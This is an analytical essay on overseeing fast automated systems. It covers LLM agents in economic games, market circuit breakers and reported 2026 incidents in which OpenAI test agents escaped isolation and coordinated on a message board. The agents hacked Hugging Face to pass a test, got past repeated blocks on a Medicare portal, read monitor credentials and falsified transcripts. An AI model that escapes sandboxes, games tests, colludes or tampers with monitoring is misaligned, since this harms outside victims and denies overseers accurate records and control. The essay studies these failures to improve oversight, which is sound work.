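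An AI agent may need less frequent attention than an early robot, but its supervisor may have to read and understand a long series of actions before approving the next one. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep busy, rises with the time each machine can work alone. It may make a small number of supervisors appear to be enough, because it doesn't measure how many mistakes they will catch, and an agent that runs unattended for longer has more time to compound an error.

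### Language models in the beer game

Researchers have also used language models as regulators, which are cheaper than volunteers and can play thousands of times. As part of a wider comparison of models and people in operations management, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested models in both of Croson and Donohue's information conditions, with 11 simulated groups in each. The models reproduced most of the effects found in human experiments, but their decisions were distributed differently from people's. They may therefore help predict whether sharing information reduces the bullwhip effect, but be a poor guide to how often a human team would fail badly.

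*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses simulated players to control how deeply players reason. Experimenters can observe that people use different strategies but can't set how deeply a person thinks. They can, however, instruct a model to reason more or less deeply, and then mix "shallow" and "deep" players in one supply chain. The instructed models may not reason as shallow or deep humans would.

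A company that lets models run its supply chain needs them to regulate it well, whether or not they resemble people. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) found that agents' orders differed from one run to the next even when customer demand and the state of the supply chain were identical. This variation is the H(R|D) in Ashby's law, and it wastes capacity unless the different orders work equally well. Other players also see it as an unexplained change in demand, so an agent meant to regulate the chain can disturb it.

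### Agents that share a resource

The beer game's players have a common goal, but the language-model agents in GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), have a reason to harm one another. Five agents, all copies of the same model, share a resource such as a fishery. Each agent's goal is a large harvest, but the resource collapses if they take too much together. They can discuss the problem, but no institution stops an agent from taking more than it agreed to.

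All but the most powerful models failed to reach a sustainable balance, and even the best model of 2024 preserved the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication was important to success. In some runs, cooperation broke down after the experimenters added a greedy newcomer.

As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains, one remedy was to tell agents how much each could take before the resource would shrink if everyone did the same. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double in number until the lake is full. Five agents can take ten tons each from a full lake, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If they take 12 tons each, only 40 tons remain, which grow back to 80. Agents given this kind of information sustained the resource significantly better. The experimenters could in effect supply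 the model of the system that the agents had failed to work out, because they had written the formula for the fish themselves.

Later versions have added elected leaders, sanctions and reputations. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents change their own institutions, whose rules are written as executable code. This is close to Ashby's slower loop, which changes a rule when it stops working. But here the regulated agents also control the slower loop, so they could change a rule because it failed or because it was inconvenient.

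### A market with an automatic enforcer

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests an outside institution more directly. The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model agents ran two firms that could both make the same two products. An earlier study had found that such agents tend to divide the market, each concentrating on one product, although nobody tells them to collude and they can't talk to each other.

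Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their written instructions also banned collusion, but nothing enforced the ban. In the third, a program checked the market against fixed thresholds every round and imposed penalties according to published rules.

The program looked for four signs of collusion: one firm dominating a product, a firm concentrating on one product, both firms changing output in the same direction at once, and outputs staying suspiciously similar for several rounds. The penalties started with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and ended with suspension from the market for a period such as five rounds. Firms could earn credits towards a lower fine by competing normally again. The program never changed how much an agent decided to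 produce.

The experiment paired each of three small models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with itself and with the other two. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. The collusion score ranged from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | Profit only | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
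| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules, or about 1.28 standard deviations, which is a large effect. It reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Runs with the same pairing are similar, so a stricter test treats the experiment as six comparisons instead of 90. The probability that all six would differ in the same direction by chance is about 3 per cent, the lowest this test can give with six pairings.

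The institution sensed outcomes, not causes. The agents wrote down their plans each round, but the program looked only at the public figures, such as output and market shares. It was therefore an error-controlled regulator, and in the runs with penalties the first one took effect at around the fifth round. The agents could also read the rules in advance, and a threat can prevent a deviation before it happens. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues stated the condition for this as

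pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $1,000 and the program catches it one time in four, the penalty must cost at least $4,000. In practice the threat was often not enough. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

The regulator needed few kinds of response because a fine suits several cases and works however the firms have divided the market. It also acted within the same cycle as the agents, so its penalties never arrived several rounds after the agents had moved on.

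The causal claim is fairly strong within this game, since the market was the same under all three conditions. It is less clear which part of the institution caused the improvement. Agents under enforcement received a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while agents under the ban received only a fixed text. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback rather than the fines. A fourth condition, with notices but no penalties, would help separate the two effects.

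The collusion score also used two of the measures that the program penalized, dominance of a product and specialization by a firm. The experiment shows that agents changed the behavior the program measured, but it is weaker evidence that customers were better off. Lower profits also suggest that customers benefited, but fines reduced profits too.

Agents can adjust their behaviour to just meet a fixed threshold. One condition for relief was a concentration index of 0.65 or less, on a scale where an equal split between two firms gives 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1. A firm with 77 per cent of the market for a product would satisfy it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledged that agents might learn to exploit such limits, and that a market with only two firms leaves out contracts, private information and the arrival of new competitors. A fined agent also could not return under another name,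 move to a different market or challenge the penalty in court.

No person reviewed a case while the agents were trading. Before the main experiment, people had tried several versions of the rules in pilot runs and settled on the best one. The results therefore support using a machine for the fast loop when people can rehearse with the system first. They do not show how quickly people could repair the rules after agents in a live market had found a way around them.

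## Observations from markets that run faster than their supervisors

Stock and futures exchanges have spent decades repairing rules for machines that act faster than people. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) noted in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* that firms whose profits depend on speed reportedly accounted for more than half of trading volume, and that the Singapore Exchange's new trading engine responded to orders in less than 90 microseconds on average. Market supervisors may need months to establish what happened in a few minutes. Most trading programs are much simpler than AI agents, but they interact in large numbers, with real money at stake, under institutions that can't follow them in real time.

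### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of them in the next fifteen. At its lowest it was down about 9 per cent. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. It focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, a broader index of American shares.

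Markets were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis. Each minute, the program's sales target was 9 per cent of the number traded in the previous minute. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next was 9,000. The program was in effect a controller that responded to volume but not to price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program sold faster.

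By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day, according to the official report, excerpted in *The Flash Crash*, a study of high-frequency trading. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard was meant to stop a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level.

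The pause began exactly when the E-mini reached its low for the day. Buyers then returned and the price recovered, although the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The timing suggests the pause helped, but this is a single case, and buyers might have been about to return anyway.

The pause also did not help individual shares, where buyers were disappearing too. About 14 per cent of securities fell more than 10 per cent below their 2:40 price, and some traded at one cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the stock exchanges and their industry advisers. Exchanges later cancelled some of the trades.

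The stock market had its own halt, which was meant to stop all trading if the Dow fell 10 per cent. The Dow fell by less than that, and even a slightly deeper fall would not have triggered the halt, because the rules allowed no 10 per cent halt after 2:30 p.m.

### Five months to an explanation

The SEC and CFTC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash, and their full report is dated 30 September, 147 days after it. The five-second trading pause did not require anyone to explain the crash first.

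Nanex, a company that analyses market data, rejected the official account. According to Golub and colleagues' summary of its findings, a flood of quotes delayed the New York Stock Exchange's price data, and this delay, the news from Greece and sales of E-minis together set off the selling. Nanex also found that the selling program waited for buyers to accept its price instead of taking whatever bids were available, and that it made most of its sales after the market reached its low. The official figures agree on the last point, since they imply that about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2:45.

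The disagreement is about what the program's first 35,000 sales did. FOW reported that before the pause, longer-term sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts and longer-term buyers bought 50,000. The gap of 30,000 is smaller than the program's own sales, so without the program there would have been more buying than selling. But that calculation assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way. In 2015 American prosecutors added another possible cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the market through large orders he meant to cancel.

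*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reports that official investigators did not find a "clear, single cause" for a similar event in the US government bond market on 15 October 2014. A regulator that could act only on an established cause would have waited five months after the other event and perhaps forever after this one.

### Price movements too fast for people

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued that people lose the ability to intervene in markets at very short timescales. They set out the evidence in an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counting an event whenever a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011, at least a dozen per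 trading day across the market.

The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made an event rarer by a constant factor. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers inferred that machines alone determine prices in events shorter than these thresholds.

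Johnson and colleagues explained the change with a model in which traders choose among strategies that react to the last *m* price movements, which gives 2^(m+1) strategies. Very fast programs must be simple, so *m* is small and many traders end up using the same strategy. With 1,000 traders and an *m* of 3, there are only 16 strategies, and the typical price swing is between 144 and 204 in the model's units. With an *m* of 15, there are 65,536 strategies and the typical swing falls to about 31. Crowding therefore makes each disturbance larger, as with the thousand agents that always switch together. They calculated that adding traders with randomly chosen strategies could shrink the swings by a factor of up to 1.4.

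Other researchers accepted that the events happened but disputed the inference. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of them, from the four months with the most, and attributed 68 per cent to "intermarket sweep orders". These orders let a trader trade immediately on one exchange, even at a worse price than others offer, if they also send orders to match the best quotes elsewhere. American rules protect only those best quotes, so a large sweep order can use up one exchange's orders at successively worse prices while better prices remain available on another. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweep orders.

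In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found 5,529 such events in large companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 per cent of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. A person could have placed such an order, so a very short event need not involve machines reacting to each other. However, their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they had to assume that trades within a second were evenly spaced.

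The criticism weakens the case for an "all-machine phase" in which feedback between programs drives most of these events. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years of American data and found that liquidity, the supply of orders available to trade against, played the dominant role. An event that lasts half a second is over before a supervisor can respond, whatever its cause, but the cause affects what supervisors should do beforehand. They could restrict sweep orders if those cause the events, but would need more varied strategies if crowding does. Prices also do not reliably correct themselves. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost reversed after a single trade, but in about 30 per cent the price regained less than a fifth of the movement even dozens of trades later.

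### Halts as regulators with very few responses

The SEC introduced halts for individual shares on a trial basis in June 2010. In May 2012 it approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down" and revised the market-wide halt, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Limit up-limit down prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either side of that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

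The market-wide halt depends on one number, the S&P 500, which a computer compares every second with the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The regulator has three options (no action, a 15-minute halt or a halt until the next day), which give it a variety of 1.6 bits. Stopping trade works whatever caused the fall, as locking the clock's hand did. The halt is purely error-controlled because it acts only after prices have fallen.

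People choose the thresholds, and they have changed them repeatedly.

| Rules | What prompted them | Falls that stop trading | First halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | One-day fall of 22.6% in October 1987 | 12% and 19% | 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Old limits thought too narrow after the market rose | 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes |
| April 1998 | Halts of October 1997 | 10%, 20% and 30% | 1 hour, or 30 minutes after 2 p.m. |
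| May 2012 | Flash Crash | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes |

The 1988 and 1997 rules set the limits in Dow points, and the table shows what percentage those points represented when the rules began. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. By October 1997 a fall of only 4.5 per cent was enough to stop trading, and after the market reopened, a total fall of about 7 per cent closed it for the day. The exchanges concluded that neither fall had justified a halt, and then switched to percentages so that the limits would rise and fall with the index.

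In Ashby's terms, these revisions belong to the slower loop. They came a year after the 1987 crash, more than five months after the 1997 halts and almost 25 months after the Flash Crash. Opportunities to learn were also rare, because the market-wide halt stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and the exchanges' review in 2021.

### How the halts performed

On 24 August 2015, amid fears about the Chinese economy, the E-mini fell by its 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The market-wide halt was not triggered that day because the S&P 500 never fell 7 per cent. Halts on individual securities, by contrast, were triggered 1,278 times, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

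Many of the trading halts on August 24, 2015 affected exchange-traded funds, which trade like a company's shares but represent a basket of other shares. Traders told InvestmentNews, in *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, that they couldn't price these funds properly while shares in the basket were halted. They widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and repeated halts in the funds themselves then delayed the recovery. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the halts in funds to a surge of trading combined with a retreat by those who normally supply orders. Both could have happened without any halts in the underlying shares, so the traders' complaint explains only part of the trouble. But it identifies a real weakness, because halting one security to protect it removes a price that traders need to value others.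 Exchanges had also halted and reopened trading inconsistently, as Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reported, and a year later they were working to align their procedures.

The market-wide halt had its first real test under the 2012 rules in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered it on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on the 16th came after one second. The MWCB Working Group found that the mechanism had worked as intended. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The slowest step was at the CME, where staff halted futures by hand after hearing of each trigger on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

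The working group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices were steadier after trading resumed. That evidence is weak, since turbulence often subsides by itself and the group consisted of exchanges and trading firms reviewing their own rules. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes over time in affected and unaffected groups (a difference-in-differences design). Volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, but people also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. It concluded that the halts were helpful on balance.

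None of the four halts could remove the cause of the fall. The index fell to new lows after each one, and on 16 March closed 12 per cent down. The Flash Crash was mostly a temporary failure of trading, whereas the falls of March 2020 largely reflected bad news about the economy. A regulator that monitors only prices can't tell the two apart. Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in an article by MIT Sloan whether it had been necessary to pause trading so often during "a major fundamental shock".

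### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

An investor who expects trading to stop at a 7 per cent fall may sell at 6 per cent to avoid being stuck with the shares. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model of a market. In the model, volatility rises sharply and trading increases as prices approach the threshold, which makes them more likely to reach it than they would be without the rule. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. The paper also finds that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall.

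China's experience fits the model. In January 2016 it introduced a trading halt at 5 per cent, which was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. A US advisory committee cited some evidence that selling had intensified as the market neared a second limit, at 7 per cent, because people wanted to trade before the market closed. The more recent *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, reports that the halts failed. The American halts of October 1997 had a similar design, with two limits close together and the second closing the market for the day. People in the industry thought at the time that this may have added to the selling after the first halt.

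The MWCB Working Group argued that the American thresholds of 2012 do not speed up selling by making investors fear a halt. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent without reaching 7, and on 16 March it fell 12.18 per cent without reaching 13. But the index had fallen by 6 per cent on only five days since limit up-limit down began, and on four of them it reached 7, so the record is too small to rule the effect out. The group also noted that prices kept falling after the first halt, but this is weak evidence about whether fear of that halt had sped up the selling before it. The wider gap between thresholds may still have helped, since investors who had just resumed trading after the halt at 7 per cent had little reason to fear an imminent one at 13.

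A different sensor might also reduce the problem. In the mathematical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker if volatility triggers the halt instead of the size of the price fall. Halts are the standard tool against panics in which investors sell because they expect others to sell, but Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) write in *Circuit breakers and market runs* that they remain "ill-understood and understudied".

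### Which of these conditions agent ecosystems meet

A halt in share trading relies on an error signal that is public, almost instant and the same for everyone. The payment network described earlier has a similar signal in its rate of failed payments. An ecosystem of agents that write software, answer customers and negotiate contracts has no single number that reliably worsens when something goes wrong. Faulty code may do no visible damage for weeks. Actions per minute are easy to count, but the selling program of May 2010 shows the danger of relying on a measure of activity that contains no information about harm.

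Exchanges can also stop every trade because all trades in a security pass through a small number of connected venues. A payment network could block every agent that uses it, and an AI provider can suspend its own agents, just as developers have paused their own training runs, but neither can stop agents that run elsewhere. To stop together, several providers would need an agreed trigger and an automatic link, since a telephone call delayed the exchanges by a minute in 2020 even though they were well rehearsed.

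Shareholders still own their shares during a 15-minute halt, and exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards. The harm done by stopping an agent depends on its task. An agent that compares prices can stop at almost any time, but one stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them less usable than if it had finished or never begun. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo the messages it has already sent. Other agents may depend on its output, as the funds of August 2015 depended on the prices of halted shares.

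A halt also has to allow time for something to improve. In May 2010 the pause gave buyers a chance to notice that the E-mini was cheap. Agents that resume with the same instructions and information may repeat the failure, so somebody would have to change one or the other during the halt. Fifteen minutes might be enough to withdraw a faulty update but not to diagnose an unfamiliar interaction between several companies' agents. If the agents can read the threshold in advance, some may hurry to finish their tasks before the halt, as investors do in Chen and colleagues' model, and add to the load that the halt is meant to relieve.

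## What has been observed of AI agents and those who oversee them

Stock exchanges' computers detect a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 within a second. The organisations that dealt with AI agents in 2026 had no comparable signal. In two well-documented cases, both involving agents run by OpenAI, the victims took between two days and nearly three months to learn that agents had broken into their systems.

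### From the first action to the first outside analysis

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. According to the timeline OpenAI published on 26 August, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

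Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

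The other case began earlier but came to light later. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs, but did not email the Australian government until 10 September. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

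| Stage | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim learns of it | By 13 July (day 2) | 10 September, by email (day 84) |
| OpenAI learns of it | 19–20 July (days 8–9) | By 12 August (day 55) |
| Containment | Hugging Face cuts access on 13 July; OpenAI starts stopping the test on 19 July | OpenAI finds no sign of continuing access |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September (day 98) |
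| Outside analysis | 26 August (day 46) | Government review, announced 24 September |

A case becomes known only when somebody detects and discloses it, and the company running the agents usually does both. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April, and in September, Google confirmed a case from May. According to The Decoder, the AI research institute METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. An average delay calculated from such cases would probably be too short, because it would leave out breaches nobody has noticed yet.

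### How much there was to watch

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found each other through an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The public had previously heard of only one or two attacking agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

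The traffic averaged nine or ten messages a minute. Someone who read one message every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 24 working days to read them all. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message, so their number must have doubled about once an hour or faster. Growth then slowed, since the total after five days was only about 24 times as large.

The investigators could not read everything either. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Delegating the analysis was amplification in Ashby's sense, and it made their analysis somewhat less accurate.

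Hugging Face had already relied on the same method in the emergency. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Institutions that plan to use AI to keep up with AI agents may face the same problem, and it would be better to discover it before an emergency.

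Transcripts can also mislead the people who rely on them. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. Both findings could be correct, because a log can be complete and still contain a misleading command.

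The 70,000 messages are a fair measure of what overseers would have had to read, but they overstate the variety of responses OpenAI needed. A single response, stopping the test, would have dealt with every agent on the board, and OpenAI could have done this at any time. Its staff only needed to recognise that agents which were supposed to be isolated were talking to each other, not to understand the messages in detail.

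Explaining the attack did require the details, and the explanations still differ. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. As after the Flash Crash, people still disagreed about the causes once the emergency was over, and nobody had to settle that disagreement before stopping the test.

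OpenAI defined the period that the investigators examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, so most of what is known about what OpenAI's staff saw and did comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

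### Alerts, halts and restarts

OpenAI's staff had several chances to act before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on a shared server that supplied them with software packages.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account of May mentions no halt |
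| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared server had failed, and agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the test the same day and blocked it entirely on 20 July |
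| 25 July | The investigation had linked a research model to the attack | Stopped all training and use of the model |

The decision of 27 June is the most instructive because the earlier steps of the loop had worked. The tool detected the activity, and the staff correctly worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. Stopping the test would have been a suitable response, and it was available to the staff, but they decided against it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it was part of OpenAI's intrinsic variety but not of its effective variety. Stopping that one test might not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents that attacked it came from tests launched after 7 July. But it could have prompted a closer look at the message board. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the board's significance.

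During the first pause, which lasted about two days, OpenAI withdrew a credential that many agents shared, blocked the weak points it knew of and restricted the requests that agents could send to the server. The repaired server came online early on 6 July, and 47 hours later agents had reached the internet again by another route. These repairs were an example of Ashby's slower loop, but they changed only the server's rules, not the agents' tendency to search for a way out.

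The investigation later found that impossible tasks were a likely cause of that tendency. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. A cause-controlled regulator could remove such tasks before a test begins with little effort, but only after learning that impossible tasks lead agents to probe their surroundings. OpenAI established this by studying the errors.

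Missing the signals in May also mattered for later models, because training continued. Training rewards behaviour that leads to success, even by unintended means. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. The agents that built the message board in July came from a model trained while the earlier board was in use. If a fault is corrected late in training, the next model may therefore have already learned to repeat it.

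On 19 July, responders began stopping the test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. A regulator of capable agents has to worry that they will get into its sensors, a problem the designer of a thermostat doesn't face. The alert came from activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no sensor for harm its agents were doing to others.

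Even a complete stop required good records. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every task using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI clears each remaining piece of work to resume separately, rather than setting one date for everything, with restrictions on network access and requirements for monitoring and review. This gives finer control than a market-wide halt but demands more from the people who run it, because someone has to decide every case.

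### Eighty-four days and a public inbox

The Australian government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apparently did not notice the incident for about 55 of those days, and for the other 29 it knew but did not tell the government. OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before sending a full report, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings. The agency that ran the portal could have inspected it or taken it offline without a full explanation, knowing only that an agent had got in.

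The government's part of the loop was also slow. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. It went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours later. They began testing the claim after the weekend. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nothing for nine days, and the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email. Each step followed ordinary office routine, which nobody had designed for a warning of this kind.

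Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese said the agent was blocked repeatedly before it found a way around the blocks. Those refusals could have been an early error signal if software had counted them and alerted someone when the number became unusual.

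Organisations other than AI companies can also be slow to notify. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the national privacy regulator over seven years. In 71 per cent of cases, the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect, because these breaches involved personal information and OpenAI was reporting to a victim rather than a regulator. But the audit suggests that a legal duty to notify doesn't by itself produce a short feedback loop.

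The delay did little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. The error did not grow while it went unnoticed, whereas one that doubled every week would have become 4,096 times as large in 84 days. The government responded with a taskforce, a forensic investigation and a request to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. Moving the data would reduce the exposure of one old system, but it would not help the government detect another agent elsewhere.

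### Faster alarms and the people who answer them

After the July attack, OpenAI rewrote its rules for responding to alerts. Automated monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions in more of its training and testing, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when a test continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Hugging Face made a similar change after an intrusion that ran over a weekend, so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

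An hour-long loop that started when the agents first extracted data could have stopped part of the attack. It would have been too slow to keep Hugging Face's credentials off the agents' message board, since they were there 26 minutes after the extraction. But the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers eleven and a half hours after the extraction, and a pause within an hour could have stopped that. OpenAI says its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for. The changes have not ended the problem, since OpenAI had a further incident on 20 September.

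A rule that pauses work whenever there is doubt also depends on a low rate of false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff will receive about 100 false alarms for each real one, and if each takes 30 minutes to check, they will spend 50 hours a day on them. The company must then hire more responders, tolerate many unnecessary pauses or make the monitor less sensitive. The last option is cheap, but it is easy to overdo because the added risk stays hidden until the monitor misses a dangerous task.

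The agents in both cases were running in OpenAI's internal training or testing without the usual safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. When OpenAI gave its models the same hacking test with the instructions and software of its commercial products, their tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI described some of these experiments as preliminary.

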